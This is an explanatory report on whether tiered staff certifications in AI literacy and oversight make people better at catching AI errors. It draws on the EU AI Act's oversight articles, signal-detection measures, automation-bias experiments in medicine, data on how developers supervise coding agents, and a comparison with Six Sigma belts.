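# Does tiered staff certification produce competent human oversight of AI?

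## What is a tiered certification scheme, and what must an AI overseer be able to do?

A tiered certification scheme awards credentials at ascending levels, each with its own requirements. Employers, professional bodies and training companies now offer them to staff who use, check or govern artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these staff are overseers, whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system's outputs or actions and to correct, override or stop the system when needed. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign this job to competent, trained people. Whether a higher certificate makes anyone better at the job is a separate, empirical question.

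Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on consumer loans, and two employees review the decisions before the letters go out. Marta holds a basic certificate in AI literacy, which she earned in an afternoon. Jonas holds the advanced certificate from the same scheme. They see the same screens and files. If the advanced certificate improves oversight, Jonas should be better than Marta at reviewing the decisions, not just at talking about AI. He should spot more of the system's mistakes without overturning more of its correct decisions. He should also recognise when a run of odd refusals points to a fault, and know how to get the system stopped.

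### Certificates and licences

In AI, a product, an organisation or a person can be certified. Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a company must put it through a conformity assessment, in some cases by an outside body, to check it against the AI Act's requirements. An organisation can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The bank cannot learn from either of these whether Jonas can find a wrong loan decision. Staff certification shows that an individual has met some standard.

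A licence, unlike a certificate, is a legal requirement for doing the work, as it is for doctors in most countries. Marta and Jonas need no licence, so the bank could legally give their work to an uncertified colleague. An AI certificate can therefore change oversight only through what its holder has learned or how employers and colleagues respond to it.

### The ladders people can climb today

The lowest tiers require little more than attendance. Projective Group's *AI Literacy EU AI Act Compliant* is a self-paced, two-hour course, open to anyone for €100, that ends with a certificate of completion. The British government gives a digital badge to people who complete short industry-built courses on its AI Skills Hub, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface.

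Other providers add a knowledge test. Intelego's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three course levels, Beginner, Practitioner and Expert, which take about 13 hours in total. Learners who score at least 80% in the assessment get a certificate, which Intelego presents as proof of AI literacy under the AI Act but not as an accredited industry qualification.

Professional bodies look at a person's record instead. The Institute of Science and Technology's *Guidance and Standards for AI Practitioner Competence and Commitment* (2023) sets out a British register with three levels. Registered AI Technicians are at the start of their careers, Registered AI Practitioners are responsible for models or projects, and Advanced AI Practitioners lead in their field. The academic standard on the English scale of qualifications is Level 3 for Technicians (roughly school-leaving exams), Level 5 for Practitioners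 and Level 7 for Advanced Practitioners (a master's degree), though the Institute gives more weight to working experience. Applicants at every level send in a CV, copies of their certificates, a record of a year's professional development and two referees, at least one of whom must know them through work. A shorter summary by the Institute adds a written report on the applicant's competencies. Assessment is by portfolio, and the requirements don't include an exam.

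The criteria for Technician, the lowest of the three levels, are the closest to an overseer's daily work. A Technician should actively search for deviations from a model's expected output, raise them promptly, and be able to recommend that work stop. A Practitioner supervises model testing and acts when work needs to be stopped. An Advanced Practitioner owns the risk and acts to pause or halt a project. Higher levels have more power to intervene, but they involve less hands-on searching for errors and more managing of other people. A bank therefore cannot assume from the criteria that its Advanced Practitioner is the best at finding errors in loan files.

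In SFIA, the Skills Framework for the Information Age, which employers use to describe digital jobs, the higher levels also move away from the outputs, even more clearly. Its seven levels of responsibility are following, assisting, applying, enabling, advising, influencing and setting strategy. In SFIA's own AI examples, an engineer at Level 4 implements the controls that monitor a model, a governance lead at Level 5 makes sure that such controls are mandatory, an executive at Level 6 starts a company-wide policy on AI risk, and a board member at Level 7 sets how much risk the organisation will accept. According to SFIA, the skill may be similar at different levels, but the accountability changes. SFIA is a language for grading jobs, and it becomes a certification scheme only when somebody assesses people against it and awards them a level.

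China's national qualification for AI trainers, which is graded like other Chinese vocational qualifications, relies more on practical tasks. *人工智能训练师考证培训火爆 工会夜校坐满了学AI的职工* (李, 2026) reports on a course at a Shanghai trade-union night school that prepares workers for the exam. Most of the students were employees between 25 and 50 with no background in computing. Their teacher, Wang Li, said the exam is difficult because candidates must combine separate skills: working out what a task requires, which data it needs, how to clean them and which model to choose. Wang also counted judging whether AI-generated content is accurate among the occupation's key abilities, which brings this qualification closer to oversight than most. But Wang described the certificate as proof of study, and said that what matters is whether people can use the ability in real work.

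None of these schemes, as their organisers or teachers describe them, includes a test in which candidates review a batch of AI outputs, some of them wrong, and are scored on the errors they catch and the correct outputs they leave alone. Parts of the Chinese exam may come close. The British register may provide some of the same information indirectly, since a referee may well have seen an applicant find a serious fault. But the referee cannot know how many faults the applicant missed, because errors that nobody notices don't appear in a CV.

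Interface proposes three tiers based on what people do with AI, regardless of seniority. General staff need awareness, and a training record is enough to show it. People who must use AI in their jobs need training on the particular systems. People who operate or oversee high-risk systems need a documented assessment of their competence, renewed at least once a year and whenever the system changes. Marta and Jonas would both belong in the top tier because of their roles. Interface nevertheless advises against certifying anyone until there is a validated way to measure AI literacy, warning that certification could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise. It cites a 2024 review which found that the existing validated scales were made for students and the general public.

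### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, such as the bank, who use them in their work. The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and systems in products that other EU safety laws, listed in Annex I, already cover.

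Three articles bear on the people who watch over such systems.

| Provision | Who carries the duty | What it demands | Applies from | Demands a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025; present wording since 27 July 2026 | No |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | No |
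| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | No |

Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to a job description for overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable them to understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and intervene in the system or stop it safely, for example with a stop button (listed in a guide to the article by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency). For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent and trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone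 acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

These requirements apply to the provider, who meets Article 14 by building a system that a capable person could oversee. Article 26 deals with whether a capable person actually oversees it. The European Commission's *Article 26* states that deployers must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define competence or set a way to test it, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. This year's amendments did not change the wording, as the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

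Those amendments came in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed most of the high-risk duties beyond August 2026, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It leaves two gaps that matter for oversight. A type of high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties apply to it can stay exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission may limit Article 14 where another safety law already gives equal protection, though this power does not cover Article 26.

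The Omnibus made a deeper change to Article 4, which originally required providers and deployers to do their best to bring their staff up to a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms most. An employer can thus satisfy Article 4 by offering suitable training, regardless of what its staff learn from it.

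Even the older, stricter version did not require certificates. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, a law-firm summary of the Commission's guidance, reports that organisations need not issue a training certificate or similar credential and can rely on internal records. An employer who buys certificates for all staff therefore does more than the law requires by way of documentation, but may still fall short of Article 26 if the staff assigned to oversee the AI cannot do so. Sociologists of organisations use the term "decoupling" when an organisation formally adopts a practice but its daily work stays unchanged.

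AESIA's non-binding guide goes further than the articles. It recommends evaluating whether people have absorbed their training, because high-risk systems are critical.

### Notice, judge, decide, intervene

Such an evaluation would have to cover whether the overseer can monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. These four steps form a loop in the framework that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which draws on computer science, psychology and law. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Its test of effectiveness is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

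In their example, a tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist notices that the tool has given a wrong result, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. If the same mistake keeps recurring, a clinical lead may suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. This process can fail at any step. A radiologist who sees the error but assumes the tool must be right has failed at judging. One who is sure of the error and decides to override the tool can't do so without permission to edit the report.

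Gaube and colleagues also list what each part of the loop requires. To monitor well, overseers need relevant information on their screens, and they must pick it out and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, a grasp of the situation, the willingness to act, and a workable way to intervene. A course can plausibly improve how people pick out and interpret warning signs, but it can't make the software display missing information or add a missing stop button. It will also do little to offset productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly, or long stretches of passive watching, which the same researchers note people are poorly suited to. When many AI agents interact, real-time oversight may not be feasible even for well-trained overseers.

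Any test of overseers has to account for three increasingly demanding ways oversight can succeed: a person takes over when the system fails, a person finds the system's errors, or the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The third requires the overseer to leave good outputs unchanged, which is as much a part of the skill as finding bad ones.

### Two numbers, and why one is not enough

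The catch rate is the share of an AI system's errors that the overseer detects. The false-flag rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer rejects or changes. Suppose the bank's system makes 1,000 loan decisions, 50 of them wrong, and Marta and Jonas each review all 1,000. Suppose also that they correct every wrong decision they overturn.

| | Marta (basic) | Jonas (advanced) |
|---|---|---|
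| Wrong decisions caught, out of 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 70% |
| Right decisions overturned, out of 950 | 19 | 95 |
| False-flag rate | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 49 | 110 |

Jonas, who holds the advanced certificate, catches 15 more errors than Marta but also overturns 76 more correct decisions. Without a reviewer, the batch would have contained 50 wrong decisions. It contains 49 after Marta's review and 110 after Jonas's. Jonas is the better overseer only if missing an error does more than about five times as much damage as overturning a correct decision. That may easily be true in medicine, but it may not be for small loans.

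Has Jonas learned to tell right from wrong decisions better than Marta, or only to object more readily? Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems such as spotting blips on a radar screen, has a standard measure for this:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-flag rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. The result, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart wrong and right outputs look to the reviewer, regardless of how readily the reviewer objects. For Marta it is −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.8. For Jonas it is 0.52 − (−1.28), which is also 1.8. In this invented case, the advanced course has made Jonas more suspicious without making him better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and a warning email from the manager might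 have had the same effect.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a system might refuse a loan because it misread a monthly income of €4,200 as €420. If Marta approves the refusal with the payslip open on her screen, she shows automation bias. If the payslip were missing from the file, she would miss the same error without any bias, and training her to resist automation bias would not help. Both cases lower her catch rate by the same amount.

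Calculating these rates requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way to know is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among ordinary outputs and see whether the overseer catches them. AESIA suggests building a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems for this purpose, for use only in test environments.

### Four ways a ladder could matter

A certificate might go together with better oversight for quite different reasons, and each predicts something different about Marta and Jonas.

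The obvious possibility is that staff learn from the scheme. In that case, Jonas would discriminate better after the advanced course than before it, and would improve more than a similar colleague who spent those weeks on ordinary work. Marta would improve too if the bank sent her on the course. The gains should be largest for the kinds of error the course covers.

The scheme may also teach nothing and only select people who are already able. Perhaps only careful readers of files pass the advanced exam, and Jonas was one before he enrolled. The bank would still gain by choosing certified staff for the desk, if the exam tests the ability the desk requires, but it would gain nothing by paying for Marta to take the course. Comparing certified and uncertified staff cannot separate selection from teaching, because the comparison would favour Jonas either way. The bank could separate them by assigning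 the course at random and comparing staff who were assigned it with staff who were not.

Signalling explains why an employee would seek a credential. Jonas obtains it to show an ability he already has, whether or not it teaches him anything. The credential then affects his hiring, pay and promotion, but not his catch rate. The signal also depends on other people not having it. Once most applicants hold the basic certificate, employers may start asking for the advanced one even though the job has not changed, which is called credential inflation.

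Finally, a higher certificate may give staff more authority. Suppose the bank lets only holders of the advanced certificate reverse a decision without a manager's signature. Jonas, who has it, notices and judges errors exactly as well as Marta, who doesn't, but his objections take effect immediately while hers wait for a signature. If authority is the only difference, advanced holders should score no better on a test of spotting errors but should correct clearly more decisions. Their advantage should disappear if the bank gives staff like Marta the same power, which only requires changing their permissions. If Jonas's judgement is poor, the extra authority does harm, because more of his mistakes reach the customer.

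## Do people trained to oversee AI catch its errors?

Trained people catch some AI errors but still miss many. Short courses had mixed results in the few experiments that compared trained people with untrained ones. The most promising results come from training in which people practise on the kind of failure they will later face. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated tasks, and much of it from medicine.

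### Forty-four doctors and three planted errors

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, more than the roughly 13 hours that Intelego's three course levels take in total. The training covered what large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

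Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Twenty-two doctors received the recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

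Three physicians, who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to, graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

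These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases where they occurred, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the main score. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The rest could not have been misled by its recommendations, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

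The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. The result does show that doctors were still far from immune to the AI's errors after 20 hours of training, which is reason enough for a hospital not to treat a training certificate as proof that its staff will catch them.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The error-free group benefited from good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the help the other group lost with the harm the wrong advice did. The graders scored diagnoses, not the detection of errors, so a doctor who distrusted a recommendation but could not work out the right answer lost points just like one who believed it. The published scores therefore don't show how often doctors caught wrong advice or how often they flagged correct advice as wrong.

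It is also possible that a confident wrong suggestion from a colleague would have misled the doctors just as much. Qazi's team cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a human source, so the data do not show that the whole effect is automation bias. The distinction should matter to anyone who designs a course. If doctors defer to machines in particular, a course should teach them about machines. If any plausible falsehood misleads them, practice in checking claims against the case file may help more than lessons on how language models work.

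### Courses compared with no course

Researchers rarely test AI training in randomized trials. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that the evidence for educators' AI-literacy training comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They put 87 university educators through an online course that included evaluating AI outputs, then looked at the 214 chatbots the educators built. As the title indicates, the educators' tests of their chatbots did not match what users later did with them.

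*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors either to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, or to a control group that did not read it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this over-reliance. Reading a text is a much weaker treatment than 20 hours of training, but it is not very different from what the lowest tier of a commercial certification scheme offers.

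*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a larger experiment with more worrying results. In 2023 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested 758 of its consultants. About half worked on a business problem chosen because it was beyond the abilities of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write good prompts.

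| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rated coherence of the answer | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

With 119 to 129 people in each group, an 11-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups would occur by chance about seven or eight times in a hundred even if the overview had no effect, so the evidence that the overview did extra harm is suggestive at best. Still, the consultants who received it were the quickest and wrote the most coherent answers, but were least often right. A manager who judged the three groups by polish would have ranked them in the reverse order of their accuracy.

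The overview taught people to use GPT-4 more effectively, which is a different skill from checking its work. On tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants who received the overview did slightly better work than those with GPT-4 alone. AI-literacy courses often teach prompting and critical evaluation together, as the course in Lahore did, so a certificate doesn't show which of the two its holder has learned.

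Other short interventions have done better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils worked with an LLM on a science task, at least in the short term. Pupils in the control group struggled to choose effective prompts and to challenge unsatisfactory answers. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found in three experiments in a medical setting that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases in their own decisions. A warning takes a minute, so if warnings account for most of a course's benefit, the rest of the course is hard to justify.

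Training can also make people suspicious of everything. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), trained analysts became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. But earlier courses, which taught people to spot telltale flaws in AI-generated portraits, consistently improved detection of fakes and lowered accuracy on real photographs, much as Jonas's higher catch rate at the bank came with a higher false-flag rate. Spotting an AI-made image is a different task from spotting a wrong AI answer, but exams for either need to count false flags too, because counting only the fakes found would have made these earlier courses look successful even though they taught mainly distrust.

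People who know that AI makes mistakes may still not notice when a mistake misleads them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed that it had influenced them but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so how much the lecture helped is unknown.

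### Practising on failures

Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, asked the same questions about alarms and autopilots long before chatbots existed. Their work suggests that trainees need to experience failures, not just hear about them.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid gave no alarm during two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

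In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice this fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The experiment had only 23 usable participants, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

But the benefit was narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis later in the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the two groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch for missed alarms. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but paid no more attention while the aid was silent. A course would therefore have to cover each main way a system can fail. At the bank, practice with misread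 incomes might do little to help Marta when the system starts refusing everyone from one postcode.

One in five of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked up every reading they needed to prove the aid's diagnosis wrong. A manager who checked that staff opened the right screens would not have noticed a problem with these students.

By the time the aid missed its second fault, the two groups no longer differed. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 22% failed to notice the fault, against 18% of the others. The warned students had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others learned in training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, likewise found that failures change people's trust and checking more than good experiences do. The argument for simulating failures in training is that the first real one may do serious damage.

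*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, nonetheless concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey's experiments don't contradict this, because training with failures reduced some errors without preventing all of them. It barely reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, the mistake that matters most when an overseer reviews an AI system's recommendations.

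Feedback may explain why people learn so well from failures. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned within a few conversations to match their reliance on an LLM to its accuracy, but they were told the right answers after each round. The paper points out that such feedback may be rare or late in real life. At the bank it can be missing, because an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid, so Marta could review refusals for ten years and learn very little about which were mistakes.

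Real overseers also encounter errors less often than people in experiments do. ChatGPT gave the high-school students and the doctors in the flawed-advice group wrong advice in half the cases. A good system may be wrong once in a hundred cases, and Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which highly reliable automation made people especially complacent. Trained people may therefore catch a smaller share of errors at work than they did in these experiments.

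### Changing the tool instead of the person

After their first trial, the researchers in Lahore tried changing what doctors see on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in AI to one of two versions of a tool. All of them diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

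The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and orange if it was at least the benchmark but below 100%. The light was green only if agreement was complete, and even then the doctors saw a caution. Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

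Since both groups had trained, the warnings added something that training had not supplied. The trial doesn't show that redesign works better than training, because it had no untrained group. It also doesn't show what share of the loss from AI errors the warnings recovered, because no group received error-free advice. The 7.6 points can't be treated as half of the 14 points lost to errors in the first trial, which used different doctors and an older model.

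Doctors saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the traffic light may have produced the whole effect. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's past performance seemed to make people rely on it more even when it was wrong, whereas reflective questions from the AI helped them follow good advice and reject bad. The traffic light has its own weakness because it relies on other AI systems' opinions. The researchers wrote the errors in by hand, so three independent models had a fair chance of disagreeing with them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, other models may well make the same one, and the doctor would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

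An American team also changed the tool instead of training the doctors who used it. In an earlier trial, ordinary access to an LLM had not significantly improved doctors' diagnoses, and one proposed explanation was that the doctors lacked skill at prompting. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues customised GPT-4 so that the doctor and the AI each analysed a case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with conventional resources. Years of experience made no significant difference.

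The redesign probably improved diagnosis, but the results are weaker evidence about oversight. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors could gain simply by agreeing with it more. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's view, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

The researchers also noticed that the AI's opinion was not always independent of the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The AI seemed to be repeating the doctor's opinion, and an overseer may mistake that repetition for confirmation.

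Other interface changes have either left discrimination unchanged or made it worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was right three times out of four. They overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice with one interface, and 35% and 23% with another. These rates give d′ values of roughly 0.3 and 0.4, a very poor ability to tell right advice from wrong, and richer interfaces did not improve it in this study. Across all conditions, more than two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice.

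*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts meant to make people think harder about AI-written plans and drafts. One prompt, labelled "Assumptions", cut the odds of a correct judgement by more than half compared with no prompt. So employers can't assume that a redesigned screen works, just as they can't assume that a course does. But a redesign reaches all staff at once and doesn't rely on them remembering it.

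### Does knowing the subject help more than knowing AI?

No published study appears to compare holders of different levels of an AI certificate on the errors they catch. The closest is a German study of certified training in wound care rather than AI. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 210 nurses and physicians to judge from photographs whether the skin at a wound's edge had softened from too much moisture. Each saw six images with an AI recommendation, and half of the recommendations were wrong. Staff with the certified training agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and staff without it agreed with 46%.

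Part of this gap reflects other differences between the groups. After the researchers accounted for profession, gender, age, opinion of the system and skill at judging similar images without AI, certified staff still agreed with wrong advice 12.5 percentage points less often. But the certificates weren't assigned at random, so the people who sought them may have been more careful to begin with. The study also doesn't report how often staff rejected correct advice, so part of the difference could be that certified staff were more sceptical of the AI in general. Still, staff with a certificate in wounds were better at resisting AI errors about wounds, although the certificate presumably taught them little about AI. Staff who judged the images well without AI also accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

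Experience in the subject seems to offer similar protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20%, 25% and 46% respectively, so even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. A hospital that observed them only when the system was right would have seen little difference between the groups.

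In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong AI advice misled medical students most and doctors with at least 11 years' experience least. The experienced doctors were also less inclined than the students to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI had the right one, so their resistance to bad advice was not just unwillingness to change their minds. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared two levels of radiology training and found that automation bias was far less likely at the higher level, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The study included only 20 trainee radiologists, so the true effect could be much smaller.

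The advantage of expertise looks smaller outside medicine. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, and the public 75.5% of the time. When the AI gave written reasons, the two groups did not differ significantly. Expertise may therefore help overseers less with systems that give fluent explanations, as today's language models do.

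These studies compare people who differ in many ways besides experience, and weaker doctors may have left the profession before their eleventh year. But the studies suggest that the bank could put an experienced loan officer at Marta's desk as a cheaper alternative to the advanced AI certificate.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

Experience with the AI tool, as opposed to the subject, has a less obvious effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how software developers supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running code over many steps. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between one stop and the next, to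 about 9%.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. The Decoder, a news site, was less impressed and stressed that these users don't intervene much more often. The numbers fit either account. Experienced users may set the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and since the software asks for approval by default, some may only have changed the setting after using it for a while. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

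Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Without a count of the errors that users let through, nobody can tell whether experienced users are better overseers or more relaxed ones. Anthropic, which sells the product, uses these findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. It may be right, since people who approve hundreds of routine steps are unlikely to read them all, but the interruption data don't establish this.

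Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model rated each user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session succeeded. Novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success in 4% of cases and experts in 15%.

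Most of the overall gain came between novice and intermediate, with little more between intermediate and expert. The ratings don't measure certification, but if certificates tracked this kind of expertise, an employer would get most of the benefit from the lower tiers. The ratings are also partly circular, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. People who oversaw the agent well in a session were therefore more likely to be rated as experts. The occupation data don't have that problem. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of their sessions and everyone else in 26%, a small gap given that most people in software jobs have years of professional training in code.

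## Do Six Sigma belts improve results?

Industry had tiered staff certification long before AI did. Six Sigma is a method for reducing defects, and companies that use it rank trained staff by coloured belts, as in martial arts. Companies that adopt Six Sigma seem to become more profitable than similar companies that don't. There is much less evidence that a higher belt makes a person better at the work, and a programme's success doesn't prove that its belt holders are skilled.

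Motorola launched Six Sigma in 1987, and General Electric made it famous in the 1990s. Sigma is the symbol for standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. If a process varies so little that its tolerance limits lie six standard deviations either side of the average, it almost never produces a defect. Practitioners allow for the average drifting by 1.5 standard deviations over time, which leaves 4.5 between the average and the nearer limit. That distance gives the method's target of 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

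A standard Six Sigma project has five stages: define the problem, measure it, analyse its causes, improve the process, and control it afterwards. Suppose a bank keeps refusing loans because it has recorded applicants' incomes incorrectly. A project team would define what counts as an error and measure how often errors happen. It might trace most of them to one badly scanned form, redesign the form, and keep counting errors for some months to make sure the problem stays fixed. Many companies combine Six Sigma with Lean, a method for removing wasted time and effort, and call the result Lean Six Sigma.

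### What each belt is for

Definitions vary, but the role descriptions below come from ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, and from *Quantitative methods in process improvement* (ISO 18404, 2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization.

| Belt | Usual role |
|---|---|
| White | Knows the basic vocabulary and helps collect data |
| Yellow | Maps processes and gathers data on projects that others lead |
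| Green | Leads smaller projects, usually in their own area of work |
| Black | Leads larger projects, does the harder statistics and directs Green Belts |
| Master Black | Trains and advises Black Belts and plans the programme across the organisation |

The requirements for a belt depend on who awards it. A belt that requires only an exam shows that its holder knows the method. One that also requires a completed project should show that the holder has used the method at least once and that something improved.

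The American Society for Quality (ASQ), one of the best-known certifiers, requires both an exam and project work. According to ASQ's *Six Sigma Black Belt Certification CSSBB*, candidates for the exam need two completed projects, or one project and three years of relevant work. ASQ's *Six Sigma Black Belt Certification Project Affidavit/Verification Form* requires benefits measured before and after the project, and excludes simulated and classroom projects. The project's champion, the manager who sponsored it, must sign the form. If the candidate can't find the champion, another senior manager who can confirm the contents may sign instead.

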